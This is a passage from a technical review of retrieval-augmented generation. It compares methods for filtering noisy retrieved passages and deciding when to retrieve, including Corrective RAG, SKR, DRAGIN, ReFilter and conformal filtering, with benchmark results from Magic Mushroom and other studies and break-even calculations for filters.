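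Corrective RAG's benefit seems to come mostly from trimming documents, and much less from deciding when to discard all of them. With Llama 2 7B on PopQA, plain RAG answered 50.5% of questions correctly and Corrective RAG answered 54.9%. When Yan and colleagues treated every "Incorrect" case as "Ambiguous", accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. When they passed documents to the model without filtering the strips, it fell by 5.1 points, more than the method's 4.4-point gain over plain RAG.

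### Checking whether the model needs documents

*Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes SKR, a method that decides whether to use retrieval before retrieving anything for a new question. SKR first has the model answer each question in a training set twice, once closed-book and once with three retrieved passages. It puts a question in the "known" set if the closed-book answer is correct and at least as good as the answer with passages, and in the "unknown" set if the passages improve the answer. It drops questions that the model gets wrong both ways.

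Wang and colleagues tried four ways of using this idea on a new question. The simplest ignores the record and asks the model, "Do you need additional information to answer this question?" Another adds a few known and unknown questions to the prompt as examples, and a third trains a small classifier on the two sets. The best on average was a nearest-neighbour search. An encoder turns the new question into a vector and finds the $k$ most similar training questions, where $k$ is between 3 and 10. Suppose that $\ell$ of these neighbours are known, and that the whole record contains $m$ known and $n$ unknown questions. SKR treats the new question as known if

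$$\frac{\ell}{k-\ell}\ge\frac{m}{n},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{\ell}{k}\ge\frac{m}{m+n}$$

The threshold is therefore the model's overall share of known questions. With 600 known and 400 unknown questions, SKR skips retrieval only if at least six of the ten most similar questions are known. With 900 and 100, at least nine must be known, so SKR would fetch documents even if the model needed no help with eight of the ten. The rule picks out questions that are harder than usual for this model, which isn't quite the same as picking out questions it is likely to get wrong.

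If SKR classifies a question as known, the model answers without documents. If it classifies the question as unknown, it retrieves passages and puts them in the prompt without checking them. In one example, the question was whether *In a Roman Osteria* is a 19th-century work of art. The three nearest training questions were also about 19th-century art, and the model had needed retrieval for all of them, so SKR retrieved passages. The model then correctly identified the work as an 1866 painting by Carl Bloch. Without the passages, it had said that an osteria is a place to eat, not an artwork.

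The nearest neighbours of the Nobel question would probably be questions about other laureates. If the model can answer questions about older laureates well, most of these neighbours could be labelled "known". SKR would then skip retrieval, even if the model's training data ended before October 2022, and the prompt would include neither the Murakami article nor the Ernaux report. If most neighbours were "unknown", SKR would add the retriever's top passages to the prompt, whether true or false.

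Asking the model directly whether it could answer unaided worked less well than using nearest neighbours. With InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, the average score over five datasets was 65.8 with the direct question, 68.2 with nearest neighbours, and 66.4 with retrieval for every question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT was right on only about 72% of the questions it had said it could answer unaided. This matters for later comparisons because the version of SKR that Zhang and colleagues tested uses the direct question.

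### Searching in the middle of an answer

A question can also turn out to need documents only once the model is partway through its answer. In the system that Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, built, the model begins closed-book and writes a stretch of text. The system then scores each token $t_i$:

$$S(t_i)=H_i\cdot a_{\max}(i)\cdot s_i,\qquad H_i=-\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities $p_i(v)$ over every token $v$ it could have written at that point. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much a model draws on one token when processing another, and $a_{\max}(i)$ is the largest weight that any later token gives to $t_i$. The factor $s_i$ is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for everything else. A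 high score means that $t_i$ is a meaningful word that the model generated with high uncertainty and then gave substantial attention when processing a later token.

If a token's score exceeds the threshold $\theta$, the system cuts the text just before that token. It builds a search query from the 25 or 35 earlier tokens that received the most attention at that point, retrieves three passages, and adds them to the prompt. The model then continues from the cut. If a later token's score exceeds the threshold, new passages replace the old ones. If no token's score exceeds it, the model finishes without searching.

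One test question was how many people the arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, could seat. The model named the right arena and then wrote "4,250". That number triggered a search, the retrieved passage gave the seating as 3,677, and the model corrected its answer. On the same question, FLARE, an older method that searches whenever any token's probability is too low, searched after the first sentence. It retrieved an irrelevant passage because its query left out the uncertain words, including "Lewiston" and "Androscoggin", which is part of the arena's name.

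For the Nobel question, suppose the model has written "The 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature went to" and gives Ernaux a probability of 0.5, Murakami 0.3 and Gurnah 0.2, treating each name as one token. The entropy is about 1.03 (with natural logarithms). If the largest attention weight the name receives from later tokens is 0.7, multiplying the two gives a score of 0.72. Su and colleagues used thresholds from 0.6 to 1.5, depending on the model and dataset. A threshold of 0.6 would trigger a search here, while 1.2 would let the model continue without one.

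A confident mistake is more dangerous than either outcome. If the model gave Murakami a probability of 0.98 and one other name 0.02, the entropy would be about 0.1, and no threshold in that range would trigger a search. Lowering the threshold within reason may not matter much, either. Between 0.3 and 1.0, the share of exactly matching answers stayed between 29.3% and 30.4% on a multi-hop dataset. (The paper labels these results HotpotQA, but they match its figures for another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA.)

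DRAGIN also doesn't check what it retrieves. Su and colleagues describe a failure on a question about the fight song of a university in Lawrence, Kansas. The system correctly searched for the university and retrieved a relevant passage along with two about the Kansas City area, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama model still answered wrongly. The method also needs access to attention weights, so it can't be used with models available only through an interface that hides them.

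### Two meanings of rejecting context

| Method | What it examines | Decision rule | When it decides against the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Note | Question and documents | The model's written notes, with no threshold | Answers from memory or says "unknown" |
| Corrective RAG | Question and each document | Highest relevance score against two thresholds | Discards the documents, searches the web and answers |
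| SKR (nearest neighbours) | Question and the record of similar ones | Share of known neighbours against the average | Answers without retrieving |
| DRAGIN | Uncertainty and attention during writing | Token score against $\theta$ | Continues without a new search |

To see the difference between judging documents and judging the need for them, imagine replacing the Ernaux report with the tennis report. The notes in Chain-of-Note and the scores in Corrective RAG should change. SKR's decision can't change, because it comes before retrieval. DRAGIN's first decision to search can't change either, though later ones might, since passages in the prompt affect how certain the model is about its next words. (A persuasive false article could make the model more certain and so prevent another search.)

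Systems can therefore lose the same document for different reasons. Corrective RAG may discard the Ernaux report because its evaluator scores the report too low, in which case a better evaluator might help. SKR may never retrieve the report because it wrongly predicts that the model can answer from memory, and improving the evaluator or the document collection would not fix that. Corrective RAG can also let in noise by passing on a misleading document that looks relevant, while SKR and DRAGIN can do so by retrieving documents when the model could have answered correctly without them.

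Of the four original designs, only Chain-of-Note gives the model a way to abstain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the prompts for closed-book answers, plain RAG and Chain-of-Note all tell the model to reply "I cannot answer the question" when it lacks information. Rejection rates in such tests reflect both how each model responds to that instruction and how the method treats documents.

### Giving documents weights

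A system that makes a yes-or-no decision about retrieved text loses any useful evidence in what it rejects. *ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each retrieved token, so that every token can contribute a little or a lot. The weights were meant to address a problem with retrieving more passages. As the number of passages increased, evidence recall (how often the retrieved passages included the gold evidence) kept rising, but answer accuracy peaked and then fell.

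Retrieving more passages can raise recall but lower accuracy. Suppose, for example, that five passages include the evidence for 70% of questions, and that the model answers 80% of those questions correctly. With 20 passages, the evidence is included for 85% of questions, but the extra noise lowers the model's success rate on them to 60%. Leaving aside answers from memory, accuracy falls from 56% to 51% even though recall has risen by 15 points. Chen, Ke and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to the irrelevant, redundant and conflicting passages that are included when more are retrieved.

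ReFilter keeps the passages out of the prompt altogether. An encoder turns each of their tokens into a vector $C_j$, and the system combines these vectors with $h$, the language model's internal state at the end of its input:

$$\gamma_j=\sigma\!\left(W^{\top}[C_j;h]+a\right),\qquad r=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_j \mu_j\gamma_j C_j\Big),\qquad h'=h+\alpha r$$

The gate $\gamma_j$ estimates how useful token $j$ is for this question. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $W$, $a$ and $\mu_j$ are learned in training. The weight $\mu_j$ is for the token's position and can favour passages that the retriever ranked highly. The system adds up the weighted vectors, rescales the total and adds it to the model's state. Training rewards correct answers and penalises large gates, which pushes ReFilter to rely on fewer tokens. In the Nobel example, the name in the Ernaux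 report might get a gate of 0.9 and the tennis scores 0.05.

With Llama 3 8B, ReFilter had an average F1 score of 36.9 on four question sets after training on each of them, and 33.3 after training only on general data. Putting the passages in the prompt gave 30.3. Some of that difference may come from the extra training, which the prompt method didn't have. The gate's contribution is also unclear. With a smaller model, removing the gate lowered the average from 25.2 to 24.4 but raised the score on two of the four sets. Weighting whole chunks instead of single tokens gave an average of 24.1.

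Like the retriever's similarity score, the gate doesn't check facts, so the name in the Murakami article could get as high a weight as the name in the Ernaux report. The equations also suggest that ReFilter can favour some tokens over others but has no obvious way to reduce the influence of all of them together when every passage is noise. LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, so shrinking all the gates by the same factor leaves $r$ almost unchanged, and $\alpha$ is the same for every question.

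### From separate rules to trained decisions

Newer work mostly uses the methods from 2023 and 2024 as baselines. *IntrAgent* (2026), for example, compares an agent that reads scientific literature with an adapted version of DRAGIN. Some successors combine the two questions that the older designs treated separately. *CCSK* (2025) builds on the idea behind SKR but also has the model relate what it knows to the external information.

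Several systems from 2026, including ERA, GRACE and CalibraRL, train the answering model to decide whether to use retrieved documents. S2G-RAG still uses a separate judge, but one that considers the documents together rather than one at a time.

Training a model to make the retrieval decision itself makes the method harder to transfer to another model. Self-RAG, an early example, trains a model to write special tokens that indicate whether to retrieve and how good each passage is. Yan and colleagues found that it answered 54.9% of PopQA questions correctly with the Llama 2 model trained for it, but 29.0% with an ordinary Llama 2. Corrective RAG, which uses an evaluator separate from the language model, scored 59.8% with the Self-RAG-trained model and 54.9% with the ordinary one.

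## What is lost when useful passages are filtered out

Over-filtering is the loss of documents that would have helped. If a filter deletes the Ernaux report along with the tennis report, the model has to name the prizewinner from memory or not at all. Users can't easily spot over-filtering, because a wrong answer doesn't show that a useful passage was deleted.

### Checking the answer against the passage

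Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, measured this loss early on. Their filter was a 407-million-parameter natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The system answers each question twice, first with the retrieved passage and then without it (closed-book). The NLI model then estimates the probability that the passage supports the first answer. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps that answer; otherwise it discards the passage and gives the closed-book answer. This filter needs an answer to check, whereas the evaluator in Corrective RAG compares a document with the question.

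Llama 2 13B correctly named Steve Burton when asked, without retrieved passages, who plays Jason on *General Hospital*. It answered wrongly when the prompt included a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played Cooper Barrett. That passage doesn't support any answer to the question, so the filter should remove it and restore the correct answer.

On multi-hop questions, the model writes intermediate questions and answers, and the system retrieves a passage for each question. The filter keeps the passages only if they support every intermediate answer and the final one; otherwise it discards them all.

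Yoran and colleagues tested the filter with the top Google result and with random passages, taken from the results for other questions. Llama 2 13B got these scores out of 100 (the scoring rule differs between datasets):

| | Natural Questions | 2WikiMQA | Bamboogle | StrategyQA | Fermi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 29.6 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 65.6 | 27.7 |
| Top result | 41.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 62.1 | 27.4 |
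| Top result, filtered | 38.4 | 39.9 | 55.9 | 65.6 | 28.2 |
| Random passage | 28.2 | 27.0 | 39.5 | 58.4 | 22.1 |
| Random passage, filtered | 29.6 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 65.6 | 27.7 |

The filter undid all the harm from random passages and the small loss that the top result caused on StrategyQA, whose questions need unstated common-sense steps ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?"). But on 2WikiMQA, a multi-hop dataset, it also removed 16.1 of the 24.0 points that retrieval had added.

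Whether the filter helps overall depends on how often retrieval fails. On 2WikiMQA, it lowered the score by 16.1 points when the model was given the top result and raised it by 5.0 when the model was given a random passage. If a system got random passages for some questions and top results for the rest, the filter would raise the average score only if more than 76% of the questions got random passages. With a different prompt, whose worked examples included retrieved passages, random passages did much more damage (a score of 13.7), and the threshold falls to 42%. Both would be high failure rates for a working search engine.

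The filter lost so much because its probability poorly predicted which passages helped. On Natural Questions, retrieval added 11 points both when the probability was below 1/3 and when it was above 2/3. Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases per dataset in which the probability was low but retrieval had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the NLI model was wrong and the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the others, the passage didn't fully support the answer, and the language model may have combined it with its parametric knowledge. A filter that keeps only passages that fully support the answer will remove partial evidence, such as the cast list in the *Claudine's Return* question.

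Yoran and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, using 500 questions from 2WikiMQA. It then scored 66.9 with the top result and 41.6 with random passages, while a version they trained and tested without retrieval scored 42.2. So the model had learned to ignore random passages almost completely while still using good ones, and no passages had to be filtered out.

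### When a filter pays

Suppose the retriever has found the gold document along with some noise. Let $a_c$ be the model's accuracy with a clean context (the gold document alone), $a_n$ its accuracy with the unfiltered, noisy context, and $a_0$ its accuracy without the gold document. If a filter removes all the noise and keeps the gold document with probability $r$, accuracy after filtering is

$$r\,a_c+(1-r)\,a_0$$

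This is higher than $a_n$ exactly when

$$r>\frac{a_n-a_0}{a_c-a_0}$$

The denominator is how much the gold document helps in a clean context, and the numerator is how much it helps among the noise. A filter therefore has to keep the gold document at a rate higher than this ratio.

With invented values of $a_c=0.84$, $a_0=0.37$ and $r=0.6$, filtered accuracy is $0.6\times0.84+0.4\times0.37=0.65$. Under moderate noise, unfiltered accuracy $a_n$ might be 0.74, so filtering lowers accuracy by nine points. Under heavy noise, $a_n$ might be 0.45, so filtering raises accuracy by 20 points. The break-even value of $r$ is 0.79 under moderate noise and 0.17 under heavy noise. Benchmarks such as Magic Mushroom measure how quickly $a_n$ falls as noise rises.

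Cuconasu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the gold document alone, 37.2% with ten distracting passages (on topic but without the answer) in front of it, and 11.2% closed-book. By the formula, a filter would have to keep the gold document more than 57% of the time to improve on the 37.2%. That is a modest target, at least for an old model and this much on-topic noise.

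The formula overstates the benefit of filtering because it assumes that filters remove all the noise, while real ones leave some behind. A filter that deletes the Ernaux report but keeps the Murakami article could push accuracy below $a_0$. The formula also understates the benefit by leaving out questions for which the retriever missed the gold document. Removing noise usually helps with those questions, as it did with Yoran and colleagues' random passages.

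### When the answer needs two passages

Losses multiply when the answer depends on several passages. If a filter keeps each of two necessary passages with probability $r$, independently, it keeps both with probability $r^2$. With $r=0.6$ that is only 36%. If one passage without the other is worth nothing, filtered accuracy in the invented example falls to

$$0.36\times0.84+0.64\times0.37=0.54$$

The filter now loses 20 points with moderate noise, up from nine, and gains nine with heavy noise, down from 20. To break even with moderate noise, it would have to keep each passage 89% of the time. The NLI filter had a similar weakness because every intermediate answer had to pass its check, and this probably explains part of its large loss on 2WikiMQA.

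One 2WikiMQA question asks where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. Answering it takes two passages, one that names her father and one that says where he died. The first will probably mention Isabella, but the second may not. A filter that compares each passage with the question is therefore more likely to delete the second, even though it contains the answer.

### Why relevance is hard to judge

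A filter that reads passages one at a time can't detect when one passage completes another. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that relevance is hard to judge even within a single text. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To recognize that "exhausted" is relevant, a model must connect it with its subject, Bob, and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question. But attention compares tokens only in pairs. A model can combine these comparisons in later layers, but a small filter has few layers and small vectors to hold the results.

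Liu and colleagues support this with a theoretical result about problems that involve three tokens at once. A model can solve them only if its width, depth, vector size or numerical precision grows as a power of the input length $N$. They conclude that the large answering model should deal with the noise instead. The result makes the difficulty plausible, but it doesn't establish how big a filter has to be in practice. A filter that reads one 100-word passage at a time has a small $N$, so the limit may hardly matter.

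Some experimental evidence suggests that better retriever training doesn't solve the problem. Cuconasu and colleagues replaced their retriever with ADORE, which its developers had trained specifically on passages that look relevant but aren't. Llama 2's accuracy was 40.7% when the gold document appeared with ADORE's highest-scoring wrong passage, compared with 42.8% when it appeared with a wrong passage from the original retriever, so ADORE's high-ranking wrong passages were at least as distracting.

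Leaving the job to the answering model has its own difficulty, according to Liu and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta W$ to the matrix $W$ that determines attention, so the score between tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ becomes

$$x_i^{\top}Wx_j+x_i^{\top}\Delta W\,x_j$$

The update added to each token's attention score should be very negative for noise. It should be nearly constant across relevant tokens, because attention depends on the differences between scores. If the update adds 0.7 more to one relevant token than to another, the first token's attention relative to the second doubles ($e^{0.7}\approx2$), which may disturb how the model reasons about the evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore pass the update through a curve that is steep near zero and then flattens, to separate noise sharply from evidence while treating moderately relevant tokens alike.

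They tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B the gold documents and three distracting ones. Its average accuracy over five datasets was 50.2% before training, 72.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.2% with the curve. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, so the trade-off they describe seems fairly mild in practice.

A much simpler change, putting the question before the documents, also helped, and it discards no evidence. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so when the question comes last, the model can't use it when processing the documents. Putting the question first raised the untrained Llama model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.7% to 52.4%, and GPT-4o's from 56.3% to 61.2%.

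### Stronger models may need little filtering

If a model handles noise well, $a_n$ is close to $a_c$ and even a good filter helps little. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this with ordinary search results instead of constructed noise. They gave 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 1,500 questions, in three different orders. They measured how often an answer with passages was at least as good as the closed-book answer, how often adding more passages left the answer at least as good, and how little the order mattered. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, overall accuracy generally rose with the number of passages.

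Cao and colleagues also asked each model to pick out the relevant passages first and then answer from those alone. This filtering did not make the models more robust. The researchers suspect that a real search engine's mistakes are harder to recognise than the artificial noise on which similar methods had worked.

These scores overstate how well models keep their correct answers when given passages. If a model gets a question wrong closed-book, its answer with passages can't be worse, so the question always counts as a success. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions would score 40% even if retrieval ruined every answer it knew. Larger models also tended to score lower, because they had more correct answers to lose.

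Mistral Large, for instance, lost correct closed-book answers on about 14% of the questions, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval than without. If it had kept all those answers, its accuracy with retrieval would have been about 12 points higher. Showing a model its own closed-book answer alongside the passages reduced such losses but also tended to limit the best accuracy the model could reach with retrieval. So filtering seems to add little on average for these models, although they would still benefit considerably from setting the passages aside at the right times.

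### Can useless passages help?

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that noise can improve answers. When they added eight random Wikipedia passages before the gold document, the accuracy of the small model MPT rose from 21.5% to 29.1%. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage but rose to 58.6% with 14. Adding 15 random passages to four that the retriever had found raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit text and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text might keep the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens, but they did not have a full explanation.

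Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and then changed the set-up. The original experiment cut answers off after 15 tokens, gave chat models plain text instead of their chat format, and included the "NO-RES" instruction. Under those original conditions, three newer models (Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) did best with the gold document alone. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 14.6% with no random passages to 68.7% with 12, mainly because the passages stopped it from producing placeholder text such as a row of underscores. With the gold document alone, 73.6% of its outputs contained such text, and nearly all of those were wrong.

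Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the "NO-RES" instruction. The benefit disappeared:

| | Gold document only | With 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 86.8% |

The changes raised Llama 2's accuracy with the gold document by 20 points. Adding random passages in the original set-up had raised it by only about two points. Some of the earlier errors were unnecessary refusals. When Llama 2 received only the gold document, with the chat format and the longer limit but the old instruction, about half of its wrong outputs contained "NO-RES".

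In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defend a broader version of the claim. They classify three of the seven kinds of noise in their benchmark, NoiserBench, as beneficial: off-topic passages, text mixed with web addresses or code, and ungrammatical strings of words. The models chose from four options, including "Uncertain". With the gold document alone, Llama 3 8B averaged 86.6% over seven datasets. Adding ungrammatical strings raised the average to 89.9%, while adding passages that supported a false answer lowered it to 45.6%. Adding on-topic passages without the answer lowered the gold-only average by just 1.2 points.

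The headline average across models is less convincing. On one dataset, word strings raised the mean accuracy of eight models from 72.2% to 79.7%, but most of the gain came from Llama 2 13B, which went from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained 2.4 points on average. Llama 2's original score was barely above chance with four options, even though the gold document was in the prompt, so it was probably having trouble with the format, much as Llama 3 had with the blank form. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence. But when they compared 100 outputs per dataset by hand, the reasoning was clearer with noise in an average of 37 cases and clearer without it in 31.

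Mazuryk and colleagues did not repeat this multiple-choice test, so its gain of two or three points may still be real. The gain suggests that deleting plainly irrelevant passages, like the tennis report, has little value, though it isn't a reason to add noise to a working system. With the revised set-up, Llama 2's accuracy was 81.3% on a clean context and 78.9% with 14 random passages. If its closed-book accuracy is still about 11%, a filter would have to keep the gold document about 97% of the time to break even. For ten distracting passages under the original set-up, the break-even rate was 57%.

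### Fixing the share of relevant passages to keep

Most filters use a threshold chosen by trial and error, so nobody knows $r$ in advance. In conformal filtering, the operator instead chooses the share of relevant passages to keep, and labelled examples determine the threshold. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to snippets of about 500 characters.

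The method needs a score $A(q,s)$ for how irrelevant snippet $s$ looks for question $q$, and a calibration set with $n$ snippets that somebody has labelled relevant. If the operator is willing to lose a share $\alpha$ of the relevant snippets, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of the $n$ scores, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The filter keeps every new snippet that scores at or below the threshold. Suppose there are 99 relevant calibration snippets and $\alpha=0.1$, so $k=90$. A new relevant snippet is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It passes if it takes one of the first 90, so it has at least a 90% chance of being kept. This holds even if the scoring method is poor, but a poor method will let more noise through.

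Chakraborty and colleagues tried two scores for filtering passages, one based on vector similarity and the other on GPT-4o's relevance ratings. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. On the NeuCLIR collection, they measured how well those answers covered the facts that human assessors had listed. Without a filter, the coverage score was 0.69.

| Relevant snippets to keep | Vector similarity: answer score / context removed | GPT-4o rating: answer score / context removed |
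|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.72 / 22.2% | 0.71 / 46.5% |
| 90% | 0.70 / 35.0% | 0.70 / 58.0% |
| 80% | 0.68 / 52.8% | 0.68 / 57.8% |

The gains at 95% and 90% were statistically significant but small, and the losses at 80% were too small to distinguish from chance. The more practical benefit is a much shorter prompt. By comparison, keeping the 30 best snippets per question removed 30% of the context but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets.

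The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that new questions and snippets resemble the calibration ones as if they had all been shuffled together. It may fail if users start asking about different subjects. The relevance labels came from Llama 3.3 70B, and Chakraborty and colleagues checked a tenth of them by hand, so the guarantee covers keeping snippets that Llama would label relevant.

The 90% is also an average, so a filter can keep nearly all the evidence for easy questions and much less for those whose evidence looks unrelated, such as the passage about the death of Isabella's father. If every question needs two snippets, a 90% guarantee for single snippets ensures only that the filter keeps both at least 80% of the time. Fixing $r$ also isn't enough to decide whether to filter, because the break-even value depends on $a_c$, $a_n$ and $a_0$ too, which the calibration doesn't measure.

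### A calibrated filter that changed one prompt in 75

Even a filter that meets its guarantee may make no difference. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) studied an assistant that summarises old conversations and can put parts of the originals back into the prompt. In one case, a user asked how long they had been watching comedy specials before they performed at an open-mic night. The summary mentioned the performance but not how long they had been watching.

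Each of the 75 questions came with 15 to 18 chunks of old conversation. The filter scored chunks with BM25, which measures how many words a text shares with a query and gives more weight to rare words. To calibrate the filter, Knight and colleagues counted a chunk as helpful if restoring it alone corrected an answer that the model, Qwen3 14B, had got wrong from the summaries. They found 37 helpful chunks among 600 and set the cutoff to keep at least 90% of them. A packing program then added the chunks that passed, best first, skipping any that no longer fit in the 32,768-token prompt.

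Filtering changed one prompt out of 75 and saved 0.096% of the input tokens. The model answered the same 50 questions correctly with and without the filter. The changed prompt was for the open-mic question, where the model answered "three months" instead of the correct "two months", though the benchmark's rules also accept "three months".

There were two reasons for this. First, a few helpful chunks had very low scores, so the cutoff had to be low too, and 92% of all chunks passed it. (A random score would keep about 90% of all chunks if it had to keep 90% of the helpful ones, and BM25 ranked the calibration chunks only slightly better than chance.) Second, the prompt had no room for most chunks, so nearly everything the filter rejected would have been left out anyway. Lack of space also excluded more helpful chunks than the filter did. In a separate set of chunks, 12 were definitely helpful,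 and four of those never reached the model because the cutoff rejected one and the other three didn't fit.

Knight and colleagues then tried settings that discard more chunks. Some kept only the two or three best. Others limited the share of unhelpful chunks that could pass, without guaranteeing that helpful ones would pass.

| Setting | Input tokens saved | Correct answers out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
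| No filter | 0% | 50 |
| Keep at least 90% of helpful chunks | 0.1% | 50 |
| Keep the best three chunks | 15.7% | 49 |
| Pass at most 20% of unhelpful chunks | 25.7% | 52 |
| Keep the best two chunks | 37.3% | 47–48 |
| Pass at most 10% of unhelpful chunks | 48.9% | 39–40 |
| Summaries only | 82.3% | 23 |

Cutting a quarter of the tokens seems to have been harmless. The two extra correct answers don't mean much, since the model gained five and lost three, and Knight and colleagues had developed the method on the same 75 questions. Cutting half the tokens with BM25 was clearly too much, as the model gained four correct answers and lost 14. For 21 questions that filter rejected every chunk, so the model had only the summaries. When Knight and colleagues replaced BM25 with vector similarity, a cut of nearly the same size (46.7%) left 45 or 46 answers correct.

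## Correctness and rejection rates as noise increases

Whether a filter helps depends on how quickly a model's answers get worse as noise rises. It also matters whether wrong answers or abstentions replace the correct ones, since both lower accuracy by the same amount but can affect a user very differently. Zhang and colleagues measured correctness and rejection rate at noise ratios from 0% to 100% in their 2025 benchmark, Magic Mushroom.

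### How Magic Mushroom makes noise

Zhang and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and removed the ambiguous ones. This left 7,468 single-hop questions, which one document can answer, and 3,925 multi-hop ones. The published results cover a test set with 1,584 of the former and 841 of the latter. GPT-4 rewrote each gold document in ten ways, changing the wording and sentence structure but keeping the answer. Each question also has 31 noise documents of four types:

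- Ten misleading documents resemble the gold document but have the key fact changed. When the question is who sings with Shaggy on "It Wasn't Me", the gold document names Rikrok and a misleading one names Sean Paul. (The paper calls these "distracting", but Cuconasu and colleagues use that word for milder noise.)
- Seven low-quality documents are on topic but contain other false statements, very little information or broken formatting.
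- Seven inconsequential documents are accurate and on topic but lack the answer, like the Gurnah report.
- Seven irrelevant documents come from other questions, like the tennis report.

Each prompt contains ten documents drawn at random from these pools, so a noise ratio of 30% means seven gold documents and three noise documents. Because ten of the 31 noise documents are misleading, an all-noise prompt contains about three misleading documents on average, and fewer than 1% of such prompts contain none. A 100% noise ratio therefore tests how a model responds to misleading documents as well as to missing evidence. A 0% noise ratio is also unusual, because all ten documents are rewordings of the same evidence. The 90% setting, with one gold document among ten, is more like an ordinary search result.

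GPT-4 graded each answer as 0, 1, 3 or 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. Correctness is the average grade as a percentage of the maximum, so partly correct answers earn partial credit. (On samples of 200 answers per noise ratio, human graders gave similar averages.) The ten models came out between July 2024 and January 2025 and range from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-R1. These are some of the single-hop results, with correctness first and the rejection rate second, both in percent:

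| | 0% noise | 50% | 90% | 100% | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain RAG | 84.1 / 2.4 | 73.9 / 2.7 | 44.9 / 4.7 | 18.0 / 5.9 | 36.8 / 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SKR | 41.5 / 11.8 | 39.1 / 13.6 | 38.4 / 13.9 | 36.7 / 13.9 | as above |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain RAG | 72.7 / 13.8 | 62.9 / 18.3 | 27.5 / 37.9 | 7.4 / 45.2 | 16.3 / 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SKR | 25.5 / 55.8 | 23.1 / 56.5 | 19.5 / 58.7 | 17.1 / 60.2 | as above |
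| Llama 3.1 70B, plain RAG | 81.9 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 5.4 | 58.8 / 8.3 | 28.9 / 16.8 | 54.8 / 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, SKR | 62.7 / 5.1 | 58.3 / 4.5 | 55.9 / 4.8 | 49.4 / 7.3 | as above |

### The fall above 50% noise

With plain RAG, Llama 3.1 8B's correctness falls by about 2 points for every 10-point increase in noise up to 50%, and by about 7 points for every 10-point increase from 50% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues describe 50% as a critical threshold beyond which correctness collapses.

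That description fits the small models better than the large ones. Llama 3.1 70B loses 23 points between 0% and 90% noise, and another 30 at 100%, when no gold document remains. DeepSeek-V3 scores 61.9% at 90% noise but only 17.5% at 100%. These models can often find one gold document among nine noise documents, so much of their drop comes from having no evidence at all. The best result at 90% noise was 72.4%, from DeepSeek-R1 with the Chain-of-Note prompt.

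Because of this steepening, a filter can lose more gold evidence at high noise and still break even. By the break-even formula, a filter that removed all the noise for Llama 3.1 8B would have to keep gold evidence for at least 78% of questions at 50% noise, but for only 17% at 90% noise.

The multi-hop results are harder to interpret. With 100% noise, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.9% on the multi-hop questions, compared with 47.7% closed-book, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.2%, compared with 25.1%. Documents without useful evidence shouldn't improve on memory this much. The likely cause is how GPT-4 made the misleading documents. For single-hop questions, it received the question and answer and was told to replace the answer. For multi-hop questions, it received only a document and was told to change its meaning. In the prompt's example, a radio station that plays Hindi and regional music becomes one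 that plays only Hindi music. The changed document could still answer a question about the station's location. Some of the multi-hop documents labeled as noise are therefore probably gold, so the rest of the Magic Mushroom figures here are for single-hop questions.

### The type of noise can matter more than the amount

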